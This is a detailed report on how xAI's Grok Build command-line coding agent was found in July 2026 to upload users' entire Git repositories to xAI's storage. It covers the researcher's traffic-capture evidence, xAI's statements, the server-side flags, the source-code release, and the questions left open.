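# xAI's response to the July 2026 finding that Grok Build uploaded users' code repositories

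## What is Grok Build, and what was it found to upload?

Grok Build is a coding agent made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It reads, writes and tests software on a user's instructions, and developers run it by typing commands in a terminal, through a command-line interface (CLI). In July 2026, an independent researcher who publishes as cereblab showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that the tool was copying users' whole code repositories, including files the agent had never opened, to a storage bucket that xAI ran. Within days, xAI disabled the uploads on the server side, promised to delete the data it held and published the tool's source code.

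xAI launched Grok Build on May 14, 2026, as an early test version. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude. At first only subscribers to the $300-a-month SuperGrok Heavy plan could install it, according to Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build*. On May 25 xAI opened it to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers, according to The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026).

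This report calls the company xAI throughout, although it has had three names. SpaceX has owned it since February 2026 (Çelebi, 2026, *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers*). It became SpaceXAI on July 6 (Gizmodo, 2026) and was called SpaceXSI by the end of November (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). On November 30, it also gave the name Grok Build to Cursor, a popular code editor that SpaceX had bought (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). The tool that uploaded users' repositories is the older Grok Build, which runs in the terminal.

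### Why some code has to leave the machine

The program on the developer's computer can open files and run commands, but the language model that writes the code runs on the provider's servers and can only work with text sent to it. The program sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and whatever the session has gathered so far. The model replies with either text for the developer or a command for the program, such as to open a certain file or run the tests. The program carries out the command and sends back the file's contents or the test results, and the process repeats.

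The text that builds up this way is the model's context. Gergely points out in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that every cloud coding agent sends this context to the provider. If a developer asks why a login page fails, the agent has to send the page's code. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* quotes xAI as having advertised "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session", without saying where the line appeared. No agent whose model runs in the cloud could keep that promise, even if it uploaded nothing beyond the context.

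The rest of the project doesn't necessarily have to be uploaded too. An agent needs a way to find the right file among thousands, and a provider might want a full copy on its servers for that purpose. But Cursor, according to Gergely, builds its index on the developer's own machine and uploads only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each passage of code is about. The same article credits Cursor with building Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026, so xAI could have asked Cursor's engineers how they did it.

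Grok Build uploaded repositories as Git bundles, which contain much more than an index. A repository is a project folder tracked by the version-control program Git, together with all its past versions. A bundle packs a repository into a single file, and anyone who has that file can rebuild the project and its history with one command, `git clone`. If a developer commits a database password in January (that is, saves it into the history) and deletes it in February, the password is gone from the current folder but remains in the January version, and so in the bundle. Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved*, a security vendor's analysis, notes that a history can also reveal old internal addresses, abandoned features and security bugs that the team has since fixed.

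### What cereblab captured

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login, and put an intercepting proxy between the tool and the internet. Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so cereblab first set the Mac to trust the proxy's own certificate. After that the proxy could decrypt each request, log its address, its size and the server's answer, and pass it on. Some programs refuse to talk through a proxy like this because they accept only one particular certificate. Grok Build did not refuse.

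cereblab marked each file with a canary, a made-up string of characters that exists nowhere else, to identify which files were in the traffic. If a canary appears in a captured request, the file containing it was sent.

The captures contained two separate streams. The model channel, which any cloud agent needs, went to an address ending in /v1/responses and carried the conversation with the model and the files the agent had opened. The storage channel went to /v1/storage.

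The decisive run used one of cereblab's own working projects. cereblab put a canary in a file deep in the source folder and gave the agent the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build still sent a git bundle of about 152 kilobytes through the storage channel, and the server accepted it. cereblab ran git clone on the captured copy and recovered the project, with 47 files, the full history of four commits and the canary, word for word, in the file it had told the agent not to open. The same procedure on an unrelated project gave the same result, with that project's own canary. Both uploads were small because the projects were small. The account's "Improve the model" setting, which many users would have taken for the relevant privacy switch, was off during the main run but did not prevent the upload.

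The upload included file contents, since it contained the canary, which would not have appeared in a list of file names or checksums. The network capture also showed the server accepting the data, so it was not just cached on the local disk. In a separate control run with a similar prompt, the canary from an unread file never appeared in the model channel, so the model was not reading every file. A different part of the program packed up the repository, independently of the model.

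In a second experiment, to test scale, cereblab built a repository of about 12 GB of random data, which doesn't compress, and monitored both channels during one session. The storage channel carried 73 chunks of about 75 MB each, 5.10 GiB in all, and the server accepted every one. The model channel carried 192 KB across five requests. Partway through, the free account used up its model allowance and the server began rejecting model requests, but it accepted 76 more storage requests after that point. cereblab stopped the capture while chunks were still uploading, so the run shows that at least 5.10 GiB left the machine, but not that all 12 GB did.

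Dividing the 5.1 GiB upload by the 192 KB of model traffic gives a ratio of about 27,800, which the press widely reported. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives about 26,000, roughly the result of reading 5.1 GiB as 5.1 billion bytes, but the difference matters little. The ratio depends on how large a repository cereblab chose to build and when the capture ended, so it doesn't measure how much more than necessary Grok Build sent in daily use, although Axios and TNW both present it that way. It does show that the upload can't have been a by-product of the model's reading, because 192 KB of model traffic can't have contained five gigabytes of files. That holds even though cereblab did not record the prompt for this session.

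A separate finding concerns secrets in files that the agent did open. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in a plain text file named .env. cereblab made one with a fake API key and a fake database password and let Grok Build read it. Both values appeared unaltered in the request to the model. They also appeared in a session trace, an archive recording the session, that the program had prepared for the storage channel. cereblab cautioned that the fake values were readable words, not strings in the format of real keys, so the test would not have triggered a filter that recognises real keys, if one exists.

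The uploads went to a Google Cloud Storage bucket named grok-code-session-traces. cereblab found the name in the installed program and in a file Grok Build had prepared for upload, which gave each file in the project its own address in the bucket. The program also contained references to a component called xai-data-collector. The upload system seems unlikely to be leftover debugging code, because it had a queue, could split large uploads into parts and checked for files already stored. cereblab found no mention of the uploads in the installation script or the quick-start guide, but it did not search everything xAI had published.

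Some of the evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main results. cereblab also watched uploads from repositories of 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB, but kept only the log of the 12 GB run. In an early draft, cereblab concluded that the large uploads were failing, because it had used a tool that measured the traffic of a single process and missed the one doing the uploading. It withdrew that conclusion and noted the mistake in the published version. The two bundles are the most reliable evidence, since cereblab kept both, with their checksums.

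### What other users found

Within days, a user called wetlink commented below cereblab's analysis, reporting the same version of Grok Build on another Mac, with an identical checksum. The program's log on that machine listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories. In one session, the program queued the user's entire home directory, which on most computers contains all of the user's personal files. The log entries don't confirm that every queued upload arrived.

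Other reports are consistent with this one but offer less evidence that can be checked. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* includes accounts from two users who had checked their logs and believed that private repositories had been uploaded. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who had started the tool in their home directory and saw it upload SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines), a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos. No capture of that upload has appeared, but wetlink's log makes the account more plausible.

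The Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes a July 13 test of the same version on a dummy repository in *我只让Grok回复一个单词，它就把我整个代码库都偷走了* ("I only asked Grok to reply with one word, and it stole my whole codebase"). By then xAI had turned the uploads off from its side, and the first run sent no code. The blogger then forced the upload on and asked for a one-word reply. Grok Build sent one archive of the project from before the task and another from after it, along with the conversation, settings and logs.

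It also sent files from outside the project: the blogger's settings for Claude Code (Anthropic's rival agent), which contained a working API key for a Baidu service, and more than 30 Claude Code instruction files. The collector took these because it copied in full any file Grok Build had read, and Grok Build reads Claude Code's settings when it starts so that people who switch don't have to set everything up again. Since the blogger had to override the server's setting, the test can't show what was uploaded by default that day. It does show what the collector gathered once it ran, and in that respect the result is worse than cereblab's because the collection wasn't limited to the repository.

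### Ignored files, and what the captures leave open

Git lets a developer list files that it should ignore, and .env files are usually on that list because they hold secrets. The coverage is least reliable on whether Grok Build uploaded ignored files too. The Hacker News states that a file which Git ignored and the developer never committed stayed out of the bundle, but cites no test. Penligent reaches the same conclusion from Git's documentation, which says that a bundle holds committed versions and leaves out whatever exists only in the working folder. Gergely, however, writes that the tool uploaded every file it could find in the local folder. cereblab, the only person in a position to know, says that the .env file in the test was tracked by Git and makes no claim about ignored files.

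Only the claim about tracked files and their history rests on a capture. Penligent's reasoning is sound for bundles, and one detail in cereblab's write-up fits it. The project whose bundle contained 47 files had 298 by cereblab's count in an earlier run, and ignored files could explain the difference. But the uploads in wetlink's log and in the Chinese test were ordinary compressed archives of a folder, and Git's rules for bundles don't apply to those. Few people keep their photos under version control, so if the reports about home directories are right, Grok Build probably did upload untracked files from some machines. Any ignored file that the agent opened during a task would have gone to the model anyway.

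The captures show that code left the machine and that xAI's server accepted it, but not what happened to it afterwards. cereblab says they don't show xAI training a model on the code, and there is no evidence that xAI's staff looked at it. The captures also come from very few accounts. cereblab used a single Mac, on the free tier for the 12 GB run and on a paid SuperGrok plan for the bundles. Because xAI's servers controlled whether the upload ran, two people with the same version could get different behaviour. Axios could not establish how many users the uploads had affected, or which versions besides 0.2.93 had made them.

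## What did xAI say and do between 12 and 15 July 2026?

xAI responded mainly on the social network X, through the company's account, two members of its technical staff and Elon Musk. On Monday, July 13, it told worried users how to opt out. About three hours later, Musk promised to delete everything they had uploaded. By Wednesday, the company had published the tool's source code and acknowledged that it had been keeping most users' data by default.

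| Date (times in UTC) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 12, possibly July 11 | cereblab | Publishes the analysis |
| July 12 | xAI | Stops retaining coding data by default, according to its own statement of July 15 |
| July 13, 15:37 | @SpaceXAI, the company's X account | Says it never keeps code from teams with zero data retention, and points everyone else to a command called /privacy |
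| July 13, 18:38 | Musk | Asks users to let the company keep some data for debugging |
| July 13, 18:45 | Musk | Promises to delete all user data uploaded so far |
| July 14 | Sam Altman, then Musk | Altman calls the findings concerning, and Musk says Grok Build will become open source |
| July 15, 20:44 | @SpaceXAI | Releases the source code, resets usage limits and posts a longer privacy statement |

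The post times come from *Grok Build API Zero Data Retention*, an article on the news page of Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop. Basenor is an unlikely source, but the article lists the original posts with their timestamps.

### When cereblab published

Reports give four different dates for cereblab's analysis. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) gives Friday, July 10, and The Stack gives Saturday, July 11. TNW gives July 12, as does The Register in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* gives Monday, July 13.

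xAI later said it had changed its retention policy on July 12. That was before the findings were public if cereblab published on Monday, or about two days after if it published on Friday.

Monday is probably the wrong date for the findings. The article that gives it cites The Register, whose account on Slashdot gives Sunday, and Axios also places the findings on the weekend. cereblab retested the tool on Monday, which may explain the error. No other report supports Hyrax's date of July 10. cereblab's own page dates the tests only to July 2026, and the earliest dated comments below it are from July 13, so it doesn't establish which date is correct.

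Sunday, July 12 is therefore the best-supported date. Saturday remains possible, and the two dates could refer to the same moment, because a Saturday evening in America is already Sunday in UTC. Either way, a policy change on July 12 would have come within about a day of publication.

### Monday's statements

xAI's first statement appeared at 15:37 UTC on July 13. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS carried a translation in *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) ("Grok Build exposed uploading complete code repositories to the cloud; xAI rushes out a fix but the privacy dispute goes on"). xAI began by saying that it cared deeply about users' privacy and respected their choices. The rest of the statement differed by type of customer.

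xAI said that it never retained code or session traces from teams with zero data retention (ZDR). According to Basenor, companies have to request ZDR from xAI's sales department. xAI said it also respected ZDR when people used Grok Build with an API key, a credential for paid access to the model, instead of a personal login. Everyone else could type /privacy in Grok Build, which xAI said would turn off data retention and delete the data it had already synced.

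Individual subscribers had no access to ZDR, so for them xAI's message amounted to an instruction to opt out. Gergely interpreted the message as xAI blaming its customers for not using a command it had never told them about.

In the statement, xAI also neither confirmed nor disputed cereblab's main finding, that whole repositories were leaving users' machines. It wrote only about what it kept afterwards. It didn't mention the change on its servers that had stopped the uploads, which cereblab confirmed a few hours later, according to CBINEWS. cereblab complained that xAI was pointing people to the wrong control, because the server setting had stopped the uploads for everyone, whether or not they had opted out.

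Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, members of xAI's technical staff, repeated the company's assurances to angry developers. Musk then also responded, in two posts seven minutes apart.

At 18:38 UTC, Musk wrote that it was "actually helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data". He said he would appreciate it if users allowed this, and that the company always respected their privacy settings. At 18:45, in response to Milich's messages, he promised that all user data uploaded "before now" would be "completely and utterly deleted", and added, "Zero anything whatsoever will remain."

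Musk asked for users' data before he promised to delete it, according to the posts' timestamps. CBINEWS describes the posts in the opposite order, which makes it look as if he promised to delete the data and then went back to asking for it. The posts are also compatible, since Musk could delete the old data and still hope users would let the company keep some of the new data.

Musk went further than the company's statement by promising that xAI would delete users' data without their having to do anything. That morning, users still had to type a command if they wanted it deleted. But Musk called the deletion a precaution, which is not an admission that the company had done anything wrong, and neither he nor the company said that the default for new data had changed.

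### From Altman's post to the source code

On July 14, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the findings "concerning". OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, was already open source, so outsiders could check its code for hidden uploads. A few hours later, Musk said that xAI would open-source Grok Build as well. Gergely, who reports the exchange, thinks Altman's remark prompted the decision. The timing fits, but xAI was already under pressure from its users and might have done it anyway.

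Musk said that xAI would check the code for security vulnerabilities before releasing it, according to The Register's account on Slashdot. xAI published the code the next day, which can't have left much time for a check. Elliot Arledge, a kernel engineer whom Gergely quotes, tried to run the published tests and got more than 190 errors before any of them would start. He asked whether anyone at xAI had tried downloading and running the code before publishing it. xAI may still have checked for vulnerabilities, but it clearly released the code in a hurry.

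The promise about Grok Build is easy to confuse with a similar one that Musk made on July 15 about the social network X. He said the company would publish all of X's code after a security review and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code was the code actually running. None of xAI's statements about Grok Build that week offered such a check, though it would be valuable there too because xAI's servers control part of the tool's behaviour.

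When it released the code, xAI also reset the usage limits for all users, according to Basenor, so people who had used up their allowance could start again. This was presumably a goodwill gesture.

The company explained itself in two places that day, in very different ways. The announcement on its website, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), presented the release as a way to build a more reliable harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its commands. Developers could now see how the agent worked, extend it, and run it with a model on their own machines. The announcement does not mention uploads, retention or deletion, or indicate that anything had gone wrong.

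The privacy statement appeared on X, in the thread that announced the code. Slashdot reproduces the fullest version. xAI said there that Grok Build had respected ZDR since launch, that all users had always been able to disable "data upload" in the tool, and that it had honoured their choice when they did. (Whether it really had is a separate question, which depends on what each setting controlled.)

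xAI then admitted that "in the early beta, data retention was enabled by default for non-ZDR users." It said it had responded to feedback by disabling default retention for all Grok Build users starting on July 12, and that it was deleting all the coding data it had previously retained. The company said it now offered "complete user privacy" and went further than other major coding products. It also offered researchers rewards of $100 to $20,000 for finding security flaws.

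### How far the admission went

xAI's account, two staff members and Musk had all posted about the controversy on Monday, July 13, so CyberInsider was wrong to report that the company had not publicly addressed it before Wednesday's statement. In that statement, xAI said plainly for the first time that retention was on unless users turned it off. On Monday, it had described retention as something users could turn off, which implied that it was on by default.

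Monday's messages seem strange if xAI had already turned off retention by default for everyone on Sunday, July 12. Saying so would have reassured users, but xAI instead told them to turn retention off themselves, and Musk asked them to leave it on. Perhaps the people writing the posts didn't know about the change, or xAI rolled it out gradually. It isn't clear from the posts which is true, and the date needs checking against the technical evidence.

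The wording of the promise to delete data also narrowed between Monday and Wednesday. Musk had promised to delete "all user data" uploaded to the company, which taken literally would include data from its other products. The company wrote of "all coding data that was previously retained", which is probably what Musk meant, since he was replying to a discussion of Grok Build. The company also listed "all retained data deleted" among the things it was already offering, but said elsewhere in the statement that it was still deleting the data.

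xAI never described what it had collected. It used the terms "trace and code data" on Monday and "coding data" on Wednesday. Neither statement mentions whole repositories, Git history or files that the agent had not opened, which were the things that had alarmed people. TNW writes that Musk confirmed the uploads. He did, in the sense that he promised to delete data that users had "uploaded", but every cloud coding agent uploads some data. A user who read only xAI's posts could reasonably have concluded that the company had kept ordinary session records for too long.

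### What xAI left unanswered

The largest gap is the reason Grok Build copied entire folders to xAI's storage. Willison, writing on the day of the release, had seen no official explanation. xAI released the code as a single commit, without the history that might have shown when its engineers added the feature and what they wrote about it.

Musk's remark about debugging is the closest thing to an explanation. Gergely rejects it, arguing that Git history and files full of passwords are no use for debugging, but later guesses in the same article that a few engineers probably wanted to make debugging easier. The guess is plausible, because an engineer trying to reproduce a failure would want the whole project as it was when the agent failed. This would explain copying the current files, but it is harder to see why the engineer would also need every earlier version. Penligent mentions other uses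 for a stored copy of a repository, including backup, restoring a session remotely and training. xAI has not said which of these applied, if any.

The statements left several other questions open:

- How many users did the uploads affect, and which versions of the tool made them? None of xAI's statements gave an answer to either.
- How long did xAI keep the data? Ordinary SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers had been able to use Grok Build since May 25, so their oldest uploads could have been seven weeks old when Musk promised to delete them.
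- What did the retained data contain? CyberInsider noted that xAI had not said whether it included repository contents, Git history or credentials.
- Did anyone look at the data while xAI had it? Axios listed this among the open questions on July 14, and xAI's statement the next day didn't address it.
- Would xAI notify the people and organisations affected? It had not said, according to CyberInsider.

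Notification matters most for passwords and access keys, because deleting xAI's copy of a repository doesn't make the credentials in it safe again. Someone may already have seen them, so the owner has to replace them, and can only do so after learning about the upload. The Hacker News, Axios and CyberInsider advised users to replace credentials that Grok Build might have sent. The Hacker News (2026) included passwords that a developer had committed and later deleted. xAI gave no such advice in its statements of July 13 and July 15.

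xAI responded mainly through X. A software company would normally publish a security advisory, a dated notice that lists the affected versions and tells users what to do. As of July 14, xAI had issued neither an advisory nor a changelog note, according to The Hacker News. A developer who used Grok Build at work and didn't follow the company on X would have had to hear about the uploads from the press or colleagues.

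### Whether an explanation came later

xAI's regular channels contained very little about the matter in July. Version 0.2.98 of Grok Build came out early on July 12, at 04:37 UTC. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.98* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to xAI's products, summarises it as a patch with a stricter planning mode, some new skills for the agent and better pasting on Linux. Penligent checked xAI's changelog and status page as they stood on July 13. The visible notes had nothing about the uploads or the handling of earlier data, and the status page showed no active incident. xAI also keeps release notes for developers who use its models. In SpaceXAI's *Release Notes*, the July entries cover the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8 and its arrival in the EU on July 17.

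On July 28, about two weeks after the controversy, xAI added a section on Grok Build to its Security FAQ, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The section covers how ZDR applies to the tool, which privacy controls users have, and a screen that asks for their consent to data retention. On the same day, xAI changed the /privacy command to open a settings page about coding data, retention and training, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026). Before that, users had to type their choice after the command. Neither change covers what happened before July 13.

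Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects xAI's notes for twelve versions released between October 20 and November 5. The notes deal almost entirely with the interface, bug fixes and speed. The change most closely related to the July events, in version 1.0.65, is to how the tool handles the setting that disables telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage data.

As of early December 2026, xAI does not appear to have published a security advisory about the uploads or explained why it collected whole repositories. A brief line in a release note from August or September could have gone unnoticed, but the press covered the original findings so widely that a full explanation would probably have been noticed.

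## How were the uploads stopped, and can outsiders check that they stay stopped?

xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers. The code that had made them stayed in the program on users' machines, so xAI could start them again by changing the setting back. Outsiders can check on this in two ways. They can record what their own copy of Grok Build sends, as cereblab did, and since July 15 they can also read the source code. A recording is the more direct evidence, but nobody appears to have published a new one since July.

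### The switch on xAI's servers

Grok Build gets some of its settings from an xAI server. The program sends a request to an address ending in /v1/settings, and the server replies with a list of named values, known as flags. Software companies use flags to turn features on or off without releasing a new version.

When cereblab first captured this reply, it included `trace_upload_enabled: true`, `upload_enabled: true` and a limit of 1 GiB per uploaded file. By July 13, according to The Hacker News, the reply contained `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`. The first setting makes the program skip uploading the repository, and the second makes it skip uploading session traces.

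cereblab then ran the same version, 0.2.93, six more times and saw no requests on the storage channel. The program hadn't changed, so the new settings almost certainly explain the difference. Six runs is a small number, but this version had earlier uploaded a whole repository when the prompt told it to read nothing, so six runs without an upload are unlikely to be chance. The result probably covers very large projects too. In an earlier test with a 3 GB repository, cereblab had watched Grok Build send the pieces straight to Google's servers, bypassing xAI's. Even that upload began with a request on the storage channel, which the retests would have caught.

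The developer Peter Dedene reported that xAI's server returned the same flag for his account. According to Gergely, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS named Wes Eklund had been tracking the tool's uploads and found that they stopped suddenly when xAI changed the flag. The Chinese blogger's first run on July 13 also sent no code. Dedene's report is weaker evidence than a traffic capture because it covers only the setting, but all four accounts agree.

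xAI had not confirmed that the switch reached every account or that it was permanent, The Hacker News noted at the time. The company's statement of July 15, as Slashdot reproduces it, doesn't mention the flag.

xAI must have built the off switch before cereblab published anything, because version 0.2.93 obeyed it without an update. The blog of Verdent, a software vendor, quotes a commenter who searched the program file for readable text and found the message "Codebase upload skipped: disabled by config". Presumably xAI's engineers had expected to need the uploads off for somebody, perhaps for the teams with zero data retention.

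### Why xAI could turn the uploads back on

A flag is a sensible way to stop a feature quickly, because it works for people who haven't updated and the company doesn't have to prepare and test a new version first. To end the feature for good, xAI would then have had to delete its code from the next version.

xAI didn't remove the upload code in the days that followed. The Hacker News cites an analysis of version 0.2.99 that found the code still in the program, disabled only by a flag. Gergely, who links to an analysis by Eklund, also writes that the code remained in later updates. Both may be relying on the same analysis. CyberInsider reports that researchers warned xAI could reverse the change at any time.

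The upload code also still worked, at least in version 0.2.93. The Chinese blogger was able to force an upload on July 13 because Grok Build gives the server's settings the lowest priority. According to Hyrax, the program follows environment variables (values set in the terminal) first, then the user's configuration file, then the settings sent by xAI's server.

xAI could resume the uploads just by changing the values in the server's reply. Each copy of the program would start uploading after it next fetched its settings, unless the user had blocked uploads locally. The program's version number and checksum would stay the same, and there would be no new release or release notes. xAI could also resume uploads for only some accounts, and a researcher with an unaffected account would see nothing unusual.

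If xAI had removed the upload code, it would have to distribute a new version containing that code to resume uploads. Researchers could compare the new version with the old one, or search it for the name of the storage bucket, as cereblab did with version 0.2.93.

In practice, xAI could get new upload code onto most machines almost as quickly as it could change a flag, because Grok Build updates itself by default, as Hyrax points out. But an update would leave more evidence, since the changed program would be on thousands of disks. A changed flag would show up mainly in network traffic, which few people record, and perhaps in the program's own log. In July that log listed each queued repository upload as `repo_state.upload.enqueued`, which let the user wetlink count them.

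### What xAI published on July 15

xAI put Grok Build's source code on GitHub, a site where developers share code, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute code under this licence. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), the release covers the loop in which the agent works, its tools, the terminal interface and the system for extensions.

Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code, excluding blank lines and comments. Only about 3% appeared to be other people's code that xAI had copied in. That much code is slow to review, though the size isn't suspicious, since OpenAI's Codex has 950,933 lines by the same count. Willison wrote within hours of the release and used Claude Code to help search the code. xAI released it as a single commit, so there was no change history to consult.

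Willison found remnants of the upload system in the published code. One file, `upload/gcs.rs`, still had code for sending data to a Google Cloud bucket. Another, `upload/trace.rs`, had a function named `upload_session_state()` that now returned a fixed "upload unavailable" error. cereblab had found both file names in version 0.2.93, so the published code clearly belongs to the same program.

A function that can only return an error is a better safeguard than a flag, because no server reply can change what it does. But this function's name refers to session state, which was the archive that held files the agent had read. Grok Build uploaded the repository separately. Willison's discovery is therefore good evidence about session traces in the published code, but little evidence about the repository uploads that had caused the outcry.

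Willison wrote that the remnants "seem to have been disabled now", while The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reported without qualification that they were disabled. They probably were disabled in practice, since the flag was off and one function returned an error. But that doesn't mean anyone had read the code and established that no route for uploading a repository remained.

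Elliot Arledge, the engineer who couldn't get the published tests to start, traced the roughly 190 errors to one cause. The tests depended on helper code that the build tool Bazel makes available but Cargo does not. xAI's public instructions use Cargo, the standard build tool for Rust. After Arledge fixed the problem, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Arledge attributed all 28 failures to older bugs that the broken build had hidden. Some tests, for example, read the developer's real Claude Code settings.

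That is a respectable result for code quality, but it has no direct bearing on the uploads. It suggests that xAI tests Grok Build internally with Bazel and had not tried the public copy the way an outsider would.

### Whether the published code is the code people run

Most users install Grok Build as a finished program from xAI's website rather than compiling it themselves. The project's front page on GitHub, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, describes the public code as a copy that the company periodically updates from its monorepo, the large private repository where its engineers work. Outsiders have to trust that the finished program is built from the same code as the public copy.

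A reproducible build is the usual way to remove the need for trust. An outsider compiles the published code with the same tools and options as the company, and should get a file identical to the official one. If the checksums match, the official program contains nothing missing from the published code. The front page has no instructions for this comparison. If xAI also builds its official releases with Bazel, a copy compiled with Cargo would probably differ from the official program even if both came from the same code.

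Nobody outside xAI has shown that the published code is the code used to build Grok Build. *Grok Build is now open source*, by the hosting company Appwrite, therefore goes too far when it tells developers that they can investigate the tool's behaviour against "the same source used to build the tool", though this may be true. Musk's promise of an outside check covered only X.

At first it wasn't clear which version xAI had published. The code was labeled 0.1.220-alpha.4, a lower number than the 0.2.93 that cereblab had already tested. An update on July 16 changed the label to 0.2.101, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). The old label may have been a leftover placeholder.

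The same update explained a small file called SOURCE_REV, which records exactly which version of its private repository xAI copied. xAI engineers can use it to look up the original. Outsiders have no access to that repository, so they can only use the file to tell one copy from another.

### What the public copy leaves out

xAI published only the part of Grok Build that runs on the user's machine. A reader of that code can find out whether the program is able to upload a folder and which settings would trigger it. The reader can't find out which settings xAI's servers are sending to a particular account today, or what the servers do with the data they receive. Appwrite makes the same point about xAI's promise to delete old uploads, which no amount of reading the client code can confirm.

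xAI updated the public copy often that summer. It had reached version 0.2.109 by July 21, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 3af4d5d39897* (2026), and 0.2.121 by August 6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 393430ee4934* (2026). So the public code wasn't a one-off gesture that xAI then abandoned, and outsiders could follow the broad course of development.

Outsiders could not always tell what a change meant. On August 3, an internal component called trace-classify disappeared from the public copy. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 780d1388fff1* (2026) records the removal but does not explain what the component had done. The name suggests a tool for sorting session traces. xAI may have stopped using it, or may only have stopped publishing it.

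The function that Willison found raises the same doubt. xAI may have disabled session uploads in the product itself, or it may have put the hard-coded error only in the public copy and kept a working version in its private code. The second possibility wouldn't necessarily be sinister, because companies that publish part of a private codebase often have to replace pieces that depend on internal systems. But the public code would then be a poor guide to what the official program uploads.

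### Compiling a copy instead of trusting xAI's

Developers who don't want to rely on the official program can compile and run the public code themselves. They then know that the program matches the code they have read, and if they delete the upload functions, xAI can't use a flag to turn them back on.

After skp1995 posted *Grok Build is open source* on the discussion forum Hacker News (unrelated to the news site The Hacker News), a commenter called Sajarin listed eight projects already built on the code. One of them, gork-build, removes xAI's telemetry and blocks automatic updates from xAI. Another commenter called all the projects pointless and predicted that they would be abandoned within a year.

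Blocking the updates is important because the public code includes xAI's updater. In Medley, another modified version of Grok Build, the updater is disabled. Medley's developers warn that running it would replace Medley with xAI's official program and silently drop their changes. Someone who removed the upload code and then ran a routine update could end up with the official version again.

Outsiders can't remove the upload code from the official version because xAI doesn't accept contributions to the public repository. Anyone who wants a version without it has to maintain their own copy and keep adding xAI's bug fixes, or depend on a volunteer who does. For most of the people whose code xAI collected, that is probably more work than switching to another coding agent.

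### The bug bounty

On July 15, xAI offered rewards to researchers who found security flaws. Researchers had to claim them through xAI's bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive and pay for reports of such flaws. TraeAI (2026) reproduces the post in which xAI's account gave the link.

xAI was already paying for bug reports when it made its July offer, which TraeAI presents as the launch of a programme. xAI's terms from February 2026 offered $250 to $750 for a minor flaw and $5,000 to $7,000 for a serious one, with a higher tier for critical flaws. The July offer drew researchers' attention to Grok Build, and the published code gave them much more to examine.

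The bounty probably wouldn't pay for another discovery like cereblab's. The February terms require every report to demonstrate a security impact, and bounty programmes mostly reward bugs that an attacker could exploit, whereas the repository uploads were a feature that worked as xAI had designed it. A researcher could argue that sending passwords to a storage bucket is a security flaw even if it is by design, but xAI would decide whether to accept that. Companies also usually expect researchers to keep a report confidential until the company has dealt with it. If cereblab had gone through the bounty programme, users would probably have learned about the uploads later, if at all.

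### Trace uploads in later versions

Grok Build still had a system for uploading session traces in September. Version 1.0.20, released on September 4, changed how the program completes "turn-end trace uploads", which it makes when the agent has finished responding to a request (Tech Dev Notes, *Grok Build 1.0.20*, 2026).

The release made two changes. First, it renamed a setting that makes Grok Build wait for the upload to finish before it returns its answer. According to the notes, this setting is off by default. The setting controls only the waiting, so uploads could still be on.

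The second change affects headless runs, in which a script starts Grok Build for a single task with nobody at the keyboard. Earlier versions normally exited as soon as the task was done, and might abandon a queued upload. From 1.0.20, the program stays open to send what is left, allowing at least 150 seconds or so. Developers rarely improve the reliability of an upload that never runs, so at least some sessions were probably still sending traces in September.

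It is unclear from the notes whose sessions these were. xAI had said in July that it no longer retained coding data by default, and storing a trace is a form of retention. If xAI followed that policy, the uploads should have run only for people who had agreed to share their data, and perhaps for its own staff. This is the most likely explanation, but whether it is correct depends on how the server sets the flag for each account.

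The documentation leaves room for doubt because it treats data sharing and trace uploads as separate settings. When xAI revised the /privacy command on July 28, Tech Dev Notes recorded that the command had no effect on `trace_upload`, the setting for traces in the user's configuration. xAI's servers might still have blocked trace uploads from users who had declined to share data through /privacy, or accepted the traces and discarded them.

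The notes don't list the contents of a trace either. The Chinese blogger's forced upload in July included the whole project, so a "trace" may still include the rest of the repository. The September notes don't indicate that xAI had resumed repository uploads.

Outsiders could check much of this by repeating cereblab's capture with a current version and comparing an account that shares its data with one that doesn't. The result would hold only for those accounts and that day's flags, so the test would be worth repeating after each update. According to Hyrax, wetlink has published a script, `verify.sh`, for that purpose. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for version 1.0 or later.

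## Which privacy settings kept code from being uploaded?

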